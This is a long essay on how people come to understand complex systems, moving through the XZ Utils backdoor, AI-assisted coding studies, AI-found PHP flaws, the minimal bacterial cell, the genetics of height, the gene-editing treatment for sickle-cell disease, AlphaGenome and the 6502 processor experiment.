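In 2024 an attack on XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found in almost every Linux system, nearly succeeded because too few people knew the code well. For years Lasse Collin had maintained it practically alone, as an unpaid hobby. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that Collin was too slow and should let somebody else help. Tan gradually became a maintainer.

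In February and March 2024 Tan released two versions with a backdoor, a hidden way into the computers that installed them. On some Linux systems, OpenSSH indirectly loads a library from XZ Utils, and the backdoor would have let anyone with the attacker's secret key run commands on those systems. Tan had hidden the harmful code in compressed files that looked like test data. The instructions that unpacked it were in the released package but not in the project's public history, so people reviewing that history would not have seen them.

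Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, noticed during an unrelated speed test that logins through OpenSSH took half a second longer than usual. He also remembered odd memory errors from earlier tests. He traced both to XZ Utils and announced the backdoor on 29 March, when only test versions and a few fast-moving distributions of Linux had included it.

Naur was right about the danger. Tan, the attacker, knew the program better than anyone except Collin, and only Collin was in a good position to question Tan's changes. But Freund found the backdoor without a theory of XZ Utils. He knew roughly how long a login should take and had the tools to find out why one took longer. Open code helped him investigate, but he looked partly by luck, and a more efficient backdoor might have reached millions of servers.

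### When AI writes the code

Naur assumed that the people who wrote a program had once understood it. If an AI agent writes it, perhaps nobody ever did.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library. Half could use an AI assistant, but they were not significantly faster. On a quiz afterwards, they scored 50% on average and the others scored 67%, with the largest difference on questions about finding errors. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who just had it write the code.

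In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), Yunhan Qiao and colleagues studied 18 graduate students who added features to an existing program, with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, the students finished sooner and their code passed more tests, but they understood the program no better or worse. Someone who produces more code with the same understanding will probably end up responsible for more code they do not understand.

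Both experiments were small and short, whereas Naur's argument is about what happens to a team over years. Agents provide a different kind of evidence. A new agent has no record of a project's history except what earlier agents wrote down, so it is always in the position of Naur's second group. The team that verified xv6 therefore had its agents keep their notes in the shared project files. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes a program that translates other programs into machine code as they run. Agents working under one researcher wrote the program and its proof in four weeks. They added major features late in the project and merged each one only once the proof covered the program again. Naur thought a theory could not be rebuilt from documents alone, but these agents could at least extend software using a written record and a strict check. It helped that the same researcher was there throughout,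 and four weeks is too short to tell whether the design will last.

The Linux project requires a person to take responsibility for every change, whether a person or AI wrote it. Contributors can add an "Assisted-by" label if they used AI, but Constantin (2026) notes in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest* that the label is voluntary, so nobody knows how much of the kernel AI has written. According to the kernel's guidance, reviewers' time is the scarce resource. If an author cannot explain a change, the reviewer has to work out the reasoning behind it without help.

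### The PHP flaws

AI is also better than most reviewers at searching old code for mistakes. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger run commands on a server. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security company Calif found the first in August with help from an OpenAI model, and that researchers at Wiz, part of Google, later found both independently.

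The first flaw involved PHP's limit on how much memory a request can use. If a request reached the limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave some internal data half prepared and later treat it as complete. An attacker could use this to corrupt memory and take control. With one common type of web server, the attack worked before any of the website's own code ran.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer had noticed the first signs of this in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit. The team suspected that an attack might be possible but could not find one. Every fix they considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking extensions that other people had written. They made decisions by consensus, and only a few people knew that part of PHP well enough to help, so work stalled and restarted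 for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

The team had missed how serious the problem was. Calif and OpenAI both reported it on 11 August, Calif with a working attack, and fixing it immediately became the top priority. Calif used only publicly available models and thought, as Naur would have expected, that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than which model it used.

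The same tools have given PHP's maintainers more to read. Between July and mid-October, the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them resulted from an incomplete fix in October.

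## The minimal bacterial cell: every gene listed, many unexplained

Unlike programmers who take over an old program, biologists can't assume that somebody once had a reason for each part of what they study. In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI) in California announced a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any natural cell known to reproduce on its own. Its makers had chosen which genes to keep, but they did not know exactly what 149 of them did.

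A genome is all of an organism's DNA, a long molecule whose sequence biologists write using four letters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies into RNA, a similar molecule. The cell usually uses that RNA as instructions for making a protein, and proteins carry out most of the cell's tasks, such as breaking down sugar. Typical well-studied bacteria have 4,000 to 5,000 genes. The JCVI cell's genome is 531,000 letters long, about the length of a 90,000-word novel.

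### Four attempts at a genome

Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues wanted a cell simple enough for them to work out the function of every gene, as they explain in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which infects goats. Mycoplasmas get most of what they need from their hosts and have lost many of the genes that other bacteria use to make these things. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute had built a nearly exact copy of this species' genome from chemicals. The resulting cell, syn1.0, had 901 genes.

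For each attempt, the team designed a shorter genome, made the DNA, assembled it inside yeast and moved it into a related bacterium, which lost its own genome in the process. If the cell grew into a colony, the design worked. The team divided the genome into eight segments to test each new segment with the other seven from syn1.0.

The team based the first design on published knowledge and a limited experiment with transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at random places in a genome. If a cell still grows with a transposon in the middle of a gene, it can presumably live without that gene. They removed 440 genes that seemed unnecessary, but only one of the eight genome segments produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

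The team had counted any cell that survived, even if it could barely grow, so they repeated the experiment with about 80,000 colonies. This time they let the mixed cells multiply for more than 40 generations, and the slow ones largely disappeared. They found 229 "quasi-essential" genes, which a cell can survive without but needs for normal growth. Another 240 genes were essential, and 432 seemed unnecessary.

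In the second design, each of the eight new segments worked when the other seven came from syn1.0, but the eight new segments did not work together. The main problem was redundancy. If two genes can do the same essential job, the cell survives losing either one, so tests on single genes make both look unnecessary. The team had sometimes removed one such gene from one segment and its partner from another. As in Hardwig's model, each part worked, but nobody knew enough about how the parts interacted.

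Genes also interfere with each other in ways that Parnas's modules are meant to prevent. In one segment, the team accidentally deleted the signal that switches on an essential gene. The cells barely grew at first, but within days some had mutated in ways that compensated for the deletion.

The team identified 26 genes they might need to put back. The third design still failed until they replaced one segment with a shortened version of the original. They then removed about 40 more genes, and the fourth design, syn3.0, worked. Its population doubles in about three hours, compared with one hour for syn1.0.

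Compared with syn3.0, the first design lacked 111 genes and had 100 extra. Hutchison and colleagues mainly blamed the early transposon data, but they also concluded that they had not known enough to design a minimal genome from first principles.

### How biologists work out what a gene does

Biologists usually identify a gene's function by searching shared databases for genes with similar sequences. If one has a known function, they assign the same function to the new gene. This is called annotation, and it works because related species inherit genes from common ancestors.

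About half of syn3.0's genes matched known ones so well that their functions were nearly certain, and another 92 had likely functions. For 84 more, Hutchison and colleagues could identify only the general type of function. They might know, for instance, that a protein carries something through the cell's membrane, but not what it carries. For the remaining 65, they couldn't identify even the general type. These last two groups make up the 149.

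Disabling a gene can show that a cell needs it, but not why. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, discuss paired genes, one for a toxin and one for its antidote. If you disable only the antidote gene, the toxin can kill the cell, so the antidote looks essential even though the cell might do well with both genes gone. The team had already removed the toxin gene from one such pair in syn3.0, yet the cell still grows poorly without the antidote gene. The antidote may have a second function, or disabling its gene may disturb a neighbouring gene.

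Biologists can also compare proteins by shape, which may stay similar long after the sequences have changed. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts these shapes from the sequences. But even a confidently predicted shape may have no clear match in the databases. Mushegian and colleagues found none for part of one syn3.0 protein, which seems to be shaped like a cupped palm.

Annotation by resemblance can also spread mistakes. Suppose someone wrongly records that gene A makes a sugar transporter. Another laboratory notices that gene B resembles A and copies the label, and a third copies it from B to C. The label on C now agrees with two other entries, but nobody has tested any of the three proteins, so Hardwig's chain of reliance ends with a mistake instead of evidence. If someone later corrects the entry for A, the entries for B and C may stay wrong.

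A label that is correct for one gene can mislead when someone copies it to a similar gene. One essential syn3.0 gene closely resembles the gene for a known toxin, but its protein has a different amino acid at a place the toxin needs for its chemical reaction, so the protein may not work as a toxin. Mushegian and colleagues found that earlier annotators had apparently missed this difference. At JCVI's *Minimal Cell Workshop* (2026), Enguang Fu and colleagues reported that syn1.0's gene list had also inherited annotation errors, which partly explained why some of the cell's RNA seemed to come from places without genes.

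### Ten years later

In 2016 Daniel Gibson, one of the cell's makers, expected its relative simplicity to make the unknown functions easier to discover, according to Chemistry World's *Stripped down bacterium has fewest genes of any replicating organism*. *Unknown unknowns* (Danchin and Fang, 2016) suggested that biologists think like engineers by asking what any cell must be able to do, such as clear away damaged molecules, and then looking for unknown genes that might do it. Danchin, Fang and others used such reasoning to propose functions for several dozen genes.

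Biologists also mapped the cell's metabolism, the chemical reactions that supply its energy and materials. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (Breuer, Earnest and colleagues, 2019) reports evidence from annotation or experiment for 98% of the enzyme reactions in the map. The map also revealed gaps. For example, the cell takes in some substances, but nobody knows which proteins transport them.

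Some of the genes the team had removed also mattered. Syn3.0 cells often grew into long filaments or large bubbles instead of small spheres. JCVI therefore restored 19 genes to make syn3A, which divides much more normally. In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues found that seven of these genes were needed for normal division. The exact functions of five were unknown. The transposon experiments had missed these genes because they measured growth, and a population of misshapen cells can still grow.

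Mushegian and colleagues put the share of syn3.0's protein-coding genes with unknown functions at about 15%. The share was about the same in 2016, when 65 genes had completely unknown functions, equal to about 15% of the protein-coding genes. The larger 2016 figure of 149 genes, or 31% of all genes, also included those whose general type was known.

Mushegian and colleagues examined 56 proteins that neither Hutchison's team nor Danchin and Fang could explain. They found informative similarities for 16, including possible transporters and relatives of proteins that defend bacteria against viruses. Nobody has yet confirmed these predictions by experiment. Other groups have made predictions for the whole cell, but they rarely identified the same proteins among these 16.

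### Simulating a whole cell

Zan Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois has simulated syn3A from the start of its life until it divides. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as four-dimensional because it follows molecules through space and time.

The group gives the model the map of metabolism, measurements of how much of each protein the cell contains, and how fast its reactions run. Nobody has measured all of these speeds in syn3A, so some come from better-studied bacteria. The program calculates the common chemical reactions with equations and picks the timing of rarer events at random, so every simulated cell is different. The processes also affect one another. For example, metabolism produces the building blocks of DNA, and how fast the cell copies its chromosome depends on how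 many are available.

Simulating one 105-minute life cycle takes six days on two graphics processors, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*. On average, the simulated cells divide within two minutes of the time real cells take. The model also reproduces how long RNA copies of genes last and the number of ribosomes (the structures that make proteins) in a cell.

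This agreement is impressive, but not all of it is an independent test, because the group used images of real cells to control how the simulated cells grow. The discovery that syn3A divides symmetrically also helped both to guide the simulation and to check it.

The model uses placeholders for some genes whose functions are unknown, according to *‘Virtual cell’ captures most-basic process of life*, a news summary posted by CLÉiRIGh (2026). Nobody knows how the real cell separates its two chromosomes, so the model pushes them apart partly with an artificial force, ScienceBlog reports. The model also doesn't let several ribosomes read the same piece of RNA at once, as they can in a real cell, so it makes slightly too little of some proteins.

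The model is still changing. At the October 2026 workshop, Fu and colleagues described a better way to simulate how the cell copies neighbouring genes into RNA together. They had also found that shrinking the genome had removed the signals controlling several remaining genes, even though Hutchison's team had rules to prevent this. Andrew Maytin and colleagues presented preliminary work on the protein ring that helps pinch the cell in two.

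Other models show more physical detail but less of the cell's life. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a model with 7,193 individual proteins, in a cell half the real diameter. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* points out that two other recent models omit most of the proteins inside the cell and ignore electric charge, which may affect how the cell's DNA spreads out.

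Luthey-Schulten says that the whole-cell simulation can give "the results of hundreds of experiments simultaneously". Biologists can use it to trace how a shortage of DNA building blocks affects the entire cell, which would be very hard in a living one. But the model can predict when a cell will divide without explaining how the real cell separates its chromosomes, just as the owner of the stalling car can predict a stall without explaining it.

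### Why it has taken so long

A list of syn3.0's genes would fit on a few pages. Biologists can read its whole genome, rewrite parts of it and grow as many copies of the cell as they like. The Linux kernel is vastly larger, yet its developers can usually find someone who knows what a given part is for. Nobody has discovered what syn3.0's protein with the cupped palm does, so the limits of one person's memory don't explain why its function is unknown.

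The cell is hard to understand partly because nobody designed it. Danchin and Fang describe how evolution makes new functions out of whatever is already there, which leaves makeshift solutions. For example, one essential syn3.0 protein resembles a toxin but has lost all four building blocks the toxin needs to work. It probably does something else now, but its ancestry gives little clue to what.

Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, by contrast, led a team that assembled synthetic cells from parts made in the laboratory. She told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that she had "a full chemical ingredient list of every component". But her cells cannot yet do everything a living cell does, so they may be easier to understand partly because they are simpler.

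Syn3.0 is also more complicated than its gene list suggests. Its 473 genes form 111,628 pairs, and testing genes one at a time can miss two that do the same job. Larger groups of genes may also act together, and some human traits depend on thousands of genetic differences. Even with the complete genome, biologists cannot watch every protein at work inside a cell about 400 nanometres across.

Slow and expensive experiments may explain much of the delay. By 2016 Hutchison's team could make a whole new genome in under three weeks, but making a genome does not reveal what each protein does. To find out, biologists may have to produce the protein and test it with many different molecules. The remaining unknown genes need such experiments more than most, because about 61% of the 56 proteins that Mushegian and colleagues studied have no section that the databases recognise, compared with 11% of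 all syn3.0's proteins.

One essential protein is almost certainly a transporter, but as of 2026 biologists had not settled what it carries. Mushegian and colleagues think it may carry a sugar or the building blocks of DNA and RNA, while another program predicted niacin, a vitamin. In 2019, Breuer and colleagues had already called for experiments to identify the cell's missing transporters as an immediate priority.

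## Height and sickle-cell disease: thousands of small causes and one traced mechanism

Biologists can disable genes in the minimal cell one at a time and see whether it still grows. They can't do this to people, so they learn mostly from people's existing genetic differences. Two people's genomes differ at several million of about three billion letters. Most of these differences lie outside the stretches that encode proteins, but can still change how strongly, or in which cells, the body uses a gene. Huge numbers of them affect height, each very slightly. For sickle-cell disease, by contrast, following up one strong genetic association led to a treatment.

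### How a genome-wide association study works

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, looks for places in the genome where people's DNA varies along with a trait. Suppose that at one such place some copies of the genome have the letter C and others have T. Everyone inherits two copies, so each person has no Ts, one or two. To study height, researchers then:

1. measure many people and read their DNA at hundreds of thousands of variable places
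2. test at each place whether average height rises or falls with the number of Ts, after allowing for age, sex and ancestry
3. calculate a p-value, the probability of an association at least this strong if the variant had nothing to do with height
4. keep the variants with a p-value below 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, and check them in a separate group of people

Ancestry can create false associations between genetic variants and height. If a study mixes people from two countries, and children in one eat better and grow taller, any variant more common there will seem to increase height.

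The threshold is strict because researchers run so many tests. Many fields accept a p-value below 0.05. If researchers tested a million variants that had no effect, about 50,000 would fall below 0.05 by chance. Dividing 0.05 by a million gives 5 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, which keeps the chance of any false result in the whole study to about 5%. Many studies test more than a million variants, but people usually inherit neighbouring letters together, so the tests overlap.

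Detecting small effects therefore requires very large samples. Suppose half of all copies of the genome have a T, each T adds 1.4 millimetres, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 6.5 centimetres. The variant then accounts for about 0.023% of the variation in height, and a study needs roughly 130,000 people for an even chance of detecting it. Detecting an effect a tenth of that size requires 100 times as many people, about 13 million.

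Even a genuine association only narrows the search to a region of the genome. A variant that has no effect on height can still be associated with it, because people usually inherit that variant along with a nearby one that does affect height. *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* (2013) notes that researchers have only rarely shown the associated variant itself to be the cause. The gene nearest the variant may not be the one it affects, either. Some variants associated with obesity lie in the gene *FTO* but influence *IRX3*, a gene some distance away.

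### Twelve thousand variants

The first three such studies of height, with more than 50,000 participants in total, found 54 regions of the genome that explained only about 5% of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* (2022). *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo and colleagues, 2022) combined 281 studies of 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants separately associated with height, in regions that cover about 21% of the genome.

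In people of European ancestry, a score that adds up the effects of these variants explains about 40% of the variation in height. A guess based only on someone's age and sex is typically off by about 6.5 centimetres, and adding the score reduces the error to about 5. A score based on more than a million variants explains 45%. The average height of a person's parents explains about 44% without any genetic data, but it can't predict which of two sisters will be taller, which the genetic score can partly do. Combining the parents' average height with the genetic score explains about 55%.

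The score is much less accurate for people of non-European ancestry, which tests on Europeans alone would not have shown. It explains only 10–20% of the variation in height in populations of other ancestries, and about 10% in people of mainly African ancestry. The biology seems to be much the same, since Yengo and colleagues found similar genetic regions and effects across ancestries. But about three quarters of their participants had European ancestry, and the variants in the score are mostly markers for causes nobody has identified. In another population, a marker may be rarer or less often inherited with the cause. These differences could explain up to 84% of the loss of accuracy between European and African ancestries.

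Adding millions of participants also improved prediction more than it improved biological understanding. A study of about 250,000 people was large enough to reveal the main groups of genes involved, such as those for skeletal growth. Larger samples mostly added variants, narrowed the regions and made the score more accurate.

Researchers now appear to have mapped nearly all the regions of the genome linked to height in people of European ancestry. *Whole-genome sequencing analysis of anthropometric traits in 672,976 individuals* (2026) estimates that genetic differences account for 74% of the variation in height among participants of European ancestry in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Rarer variants contribute about a ninth of that, and practically all of their contribution comes from within 35,000 DNA letters of a common variant that researchers already knew about.

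### The omnigenic model

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height. The median variant in the genome is associated with a difference of 0.14 millimetres in height. They proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so much of the genome would matter for a single trait.

In this model, a small number of "core" genes affect a trait directly. *ACAN*, which encodes a protein in cartilage, is a plausible core gene for height. Damage to it causes short stature, and Yengo and colleagues found 25 separate associations clustered near it. All the other genes active in the relevant cells are "peripheral" and affect the trait only by influencing core genes. Because genes regulate one another in dense networks, almost any active gene is a few steps from a core gene. Each peripheral gene has a tiny effect, but they may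 outnumber core genes by 100 to 1, so together they account for most of the inherited variation.

Data on schizophrenia are consistent with this. Variants near genes active only outside the brain contribute little or nothing to the risk. But genes active throughout the body, including the brain, contribute more in total than genes specific to the brain, because there are so many of them. When Boyle and colleagues grouped genes by function, the largest group, genes for proteins that bind to other proteins, contributed the most.

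Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned the idea into equations. In their model, a person's expected height is the population's average plus a contribution from each core gene. That contribution is how far the gene's activity is from its average, multiplied by γ, the effect on height of one extra unit of activity. The variation in height includes one term for each core gene and one for each pair whose activity varies together. With 100 core genes there are 100 single terms but 4,950 pairs. A peripheral gene that pushes many core genes in the same direction contributes to many of these pairs, so weak indirect effects can add up to most of the variation. Liu and colleagues also gathered studies in which about 70% of the inherited variation in a typical gene's activity came from variants far from that gene.

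Even simple traits depend on many variants. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021) reports this for the level of urate, a waste product in the blood. The skeleton's complexity therefore can't be the whole reason height has so many causes.

In *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* (2024), Subirana-Granés, Hoffman and colleagues find the model useful but review several criticisms. If 21% of the genome accounts for nearly all the effect of common variants on height, perhaps many active genes do not affect height at all. The division into core and peripheral genes may also be too simple, and biologists have no agreed way to identify peripheral genes or measure what they contribute.

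Yengo's map counts against Boyle's claim that most stretches of 100,000 letters affect height. It is less of a problem for the idea that most effects are indirect, because the map contains 7,209 regions and researchers know of only about 460 genes that cause skeletal growth disorders when damaged. The difficulty of measurement is a more serious problem, because a biologist can call any unexpected gene peripheral. Liu's definition is more precise, but applying it requires knowing all the ways a gene affects the trait.

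### What it would mean to understand height

It is hard to single out the most important genes on the list, because the ranking depends heavily on the method. *Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025) compared GWAS with burden tests, which look for differences between people who carry a rare variant that breaks a gene and people who don't. Across 209 traits, only 26% of the genes that burden tests identified were in the top GWAS regions. For height, the gene *NPR2* ranked second in the burden test, but its region ranked 243rd in the GWAS.

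Both methods rank genes partly by factors other than how much they affect the trait. Burden tests favour long genes, which have more places where a mutation can break them. GWAS rankings depend partly on luck, because a variant is easier to detect if it happens to have become common.

Even if biologists had a complete list of the genetic differences that affect height, explaining why one sister is six centimetres taller than another would mean adding up thousands of them, most worth a fraction of a millimetre. A computer could add these up and predict the gap well, but no small part of the list would account for it, and a person who read the whole list could summarise it only by giving the total.

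Some other questions about height have short answers. In 1918 the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that if many genes each have a small effect on a trait, the trait will follow a smooth bell curve across a population. This explains why people don't come in a few distinct sizes, without requiring any knowledge of the individual genes. A similar argument shows how height could evolve. Boyle and colleagues imagine 100,000 variants that each add 0.15 millimetres per copy. If the taller version of every variant became just half a percentage point more common, average height would rise by 15 centimetres (100,000 variants × 2 copies × 0.005 × 0.15 millimetres).

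Neither argument would help a doctor change how one child grows. That requires finding a cause with a large effect and a safe way to alter it.

### From an association to a treatment

Biologists found the cause of sickle-cell disease in the 1950s. It is a one-letter change in the gene for β-globin, part of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The altered haemoglobin molecules stick together and make the red cells stiff and curved. These cells can block small blood vessels, causing severe pain and organ damage. For decades, doctors knew the cause but had no practical way to correct the gene.

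Before birth, the body makes fetal haemoglobin, which contains γ-globin instead of β-globin. The body normally switches to adult haemoglobin soon after birth, but some people keep making the fetal kind. *Clinical Trial Landscape of Gene-Edited Autologous Hematopoietic Stem Cells for Hemoglobinopathies* (2026) reports that those who also inherit sickle-cell disease have milder symptoms. Doctors might therefore treat the disease by undoing the switch, if they could find out what controlled it.

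The first step came in 2007, when GWAS linked fetal haemoglobin levels to the gene *BCL11A*, according to *Curing Sickle Cell Disease by Allogeneic Hematopoietic Stem Cell (HSC) Transplantation* (2025). *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease* (2026) reports that variants in just three regions, including the one around *BCL11A*, account for up to half of the inherited variation in these levels.

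The association did not show what *BCL11A* did, so researchers reduced its activity in cells and confirmed that it controls γ-globin, as *A Small Key for a Heavy Door* (2021) recounts. Other researchers switched the gene off in mice with sickle-cell disease, which reversed the disease's effects. *BCL11A* encodes a protein that attaches to the DNA beside the γ-globin genes and keeps them switched off.

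Doctors could not safely remove *BCL11A* altogether. People with only one working copy have more fetal haemoglobin but also neurological and cognitive problems, according to *Gene Editing-Based Technologies for Beta-hemoglobinopathies Treatment* (2022). Editing only blood stem cells would spare the brain, but *Ready for Repair?* (2020) warns that stem cells with a disrupted *BCL11A* gene settle poorly in the bone marrow after a transplant.

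The solution was to edit an enhancer, a stretch of DNA that increases a gene's activity in particular cells. Matthew Canver and colleagues searched for one using CRISPR, in which a short piece of RNA guides a protein to cut DNA at a chosen place. *BCL11A* (2019) describes how they used a large collection of guides to cut many places, and showed that an enhancer is important for *BCL11A* activity in the cells that develop into red blood cells. Later researchers cut the spot in this enhancer where an activating protein called GATA1 attaches. *Sickle cell disease* (2025) reports that this reduced *BCL11A* activity specifically in developing red cells, which then made more γ-globin.

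Vertex Pharmaceuticals and CRISPR Therapeutics developed this edit into a treatment called Casgevy. Doctors collect a patient's blood stem cells and a laboratory edits them. The patient then has chemotherapy to make room in the bone marrow before doctors return the cells. British regulators approved the treatment in November 2023, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in December. The FDA reported that 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up had gone at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The trial had no comparison group, but every patient had had at least two severe crises a year before treatment, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

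Casgevy leaves the sickle-cell mutation in place, and researchers developed it without having to understand the rest of the genome. At each step, they changed one thing and checked that the next changed as expected.

Sickle-cell disease was also an unusually favourable case. The association was strong, and some people naturally had the change that doctors wanted to imitate. Doctors can also take blood stem cells out of the body and put them back, which they can't do with a child's skeleton or brain. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* (2025) notes that biologists still can't readily trace most GWAS associations to a mechanism.

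### The field's common memory

Sixteen years passed between the first association and the approval of Casgevy, and many separate groups did the work. Geneticists can build on each other's results partly because they share a few large records.

The reference genome is a standard human sequence that gives every position an address. If a laboratory in Boston reports a mutation at position 47,239,296 of chromosome 1, a laboratory in Tokyo can look at the same place. The reference genome serves roughly the same purpose as the chart on Hutchins's ship. Everyone has to use the same edition, because the addresses change when geneticists revise the sequence.

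UK Biobank holds health records, measurements and DNA from about half a million volunteers. Carss, Halldorsson and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants*, added whole genomes for nearly all of them. Researchers with a new question can often use this data instead of recruiting their own participants. Yengo and colleagues used UK Biobank data to work out which variants people inherit together. They also left some families out of the original analysis so that they could test their scores on them.

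ClinVar is a public archive where laboratories record whether they think a variant causes disease, and on what evidence. A doctor who finds a rare variant in a patient can check whether another laboratory has already reported it. But a record's reliability depends on the evidence behind it, and copied judgments can mislead people, as copied gene labels did with the minimal cell.

### AlphaGenome

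Shared data also made it possible to train AI models that predict what a variant does. Google DeepMind released a preview of one, AlphaGenome, in 2025. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, describe how they built it without new laboratory experiments.

AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA and predicts the results of 5,930 kinds of measurement on human cells. For example, it predicts how much RNA liver cells will copy from each position, where they will cut and rejoin that RNA, and which stretches of DNA will be open for proteins to attach to. To study a variant, a researcher runs the model once with the usual letter and once with the changed one, then compares the predictions. This takes less than a second.

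AlphaGenome matched or beat the best existing models in 25 of 26 tests of predicting what variants do, but its predictions are not always accurate. In one test, Avsec and colleagues compared the predicted and measured effects of variants on gene activity. The correlation was 0.49, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.39 for the previous best model. When they set a confidence cutoff so that 90% of the remaining predictions had the right direction of effect, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the variants and the earlier model covered 19%.

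The model has trouble with regulatory DNA more than 100,000 letters from the gene it affects, and with differences between tissues. Its developers had not yet tested how well it predicts differences between individual people's genomes, a known weakness of such models. According to Adam Kosiorek's talk *AlphaGenome* (2026), the model was trained on only two genomes, the human and mouse reference genomes. This is one likely reason for the weakness. The model also predicts only what happens inside cells and does not predict how tall someone will be.

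### Does prediction add understanding?

AlphaGenome's predictions come without explanations, and nobody designed the rules it uses. A biologist who relies on it has a second system to understand besides the genome, though this one is much easier to experiment on.

Avsec and colleagues demonstrated this with mutations that cause a type of leukaemia by making a gene called *TAL1* too active. One of these mutations inserts DNA 7,500 letters away from the gene. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that the insertion would increase *TAL1* activity. The team then changed the surrounding letters one at a time in the model and found that the prediction depended on a short sequence where a protein called MYB attaches. They already knew of this mechanism, which researchers had discovered in the laboratory in 2014. Still, an opaque model used this way can suggest a mechanism as well as a result.

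A model can also predict well without having learned how the parts of a cell affect each other. *Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* (2026) describes a model called Corgi, which predicts gene activity from DNA and the levels of many regulatory proteins in a cell. Corgi could identify important regulators for particular types of cell. But when its developers simulated an experiment by changing the level of a single regulator, its predictions barely changed and were inaccurate. They suggest that one changed input may have too little effect among so many, and that the model does not account for the resulting changes in other regulators. Developing a treatment like Casgevy requires predicting the effects of changing a single regulator.

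Whether a predictor replaces understanding therefore depends partly on what people do with it. A hospital deciding which of a patient's variants to investigate first may need only a reliable score. Researchers looking for a mechanism can use the score to choose experiments. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* (2026) did this for a blood-group gene, predicting the effects of variants and then testing predictions in the laboratory.

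In the *TAL1* analysis, a second short sequence near the MYB site affected AlphaGenome's prediction only when the mutation was present. Nobody yet knows what that sequence does in a real cell, but biologists could run a similar experiment, editing the sequence and measuring whether *TAL1* becomes less active.

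## The 6502 processor: testing methods of understanding on a known system

Biologists struggle to tell whether their methods for studying cells work, because they have no known answer to check the results against. If an experiment suggests that a gene controls growth, they can only check by doing more experiments on the same poorly understood cell. One way to test a method is to try it on something people already understand and see whether it leads to the known explanation.

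### A biologist and a radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells kill themselves, worried that biologists understood less the more they published. They had written over 23,000 papers on p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, but its function only seemed more mysterious. His high school mathematics teacher had given him the idea of testing a method on a system that is already understood, and in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) he applied it to a broken transistor radio.

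The radio had roughly a hundred parts, about as many as a fairly complex signalling pathway in a cell. Lazebnik imagined how biologists would repair it if they knew only that it should play music. They would buy many identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by colour and shape. Then they would remove parts one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles, and note which damage stopped the music. One researcher would discover a long metal rod and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find radios that played without the rod but needed a graphite object instead. The two sides would argue until someone found a switch that determined which part mattered. An engineer would presumably recognise the rod and the graphite object as aerials for different wavebands.

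This approach would work on a radio with one burnt part, because biologists could see the damage and replace the part. It would probably fail if several adjustable parts were badly tuned, since they would look the same as well-tuned ones. A trained repairman could still fix the radio, and Lazebnik thought this was because engineers share a formal language. Circuit diagrams use standard symbols and include quantities, such as a capacitor's capacitance, so an engineer can spot an amplifier in an unfamiliar device. He noted that a human brain can keep track of only so many variables, and that a formal language partly makes up for this by letting many people combine their efforts.

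Lazebnik's essay was satire, and nobody carried out the experiments. The radio stayed broken, partly because he had lost its circuit diagram.

### Three games on a simulated chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) used methods from brain research to experiment on the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. It has 3,510 transistors, not counting simpler ones that only hold a wire at a fixed voltage. They simulated the chip as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as an animal's behaviour.

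Engineers understand this chip thoroughly. It reads an instruction, such as "add these two numbers", from memory and decodes it into signals that switch on the right circuits. An adder then calculates the sum, and the chip stores it in a register. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard methods would lead to this description.

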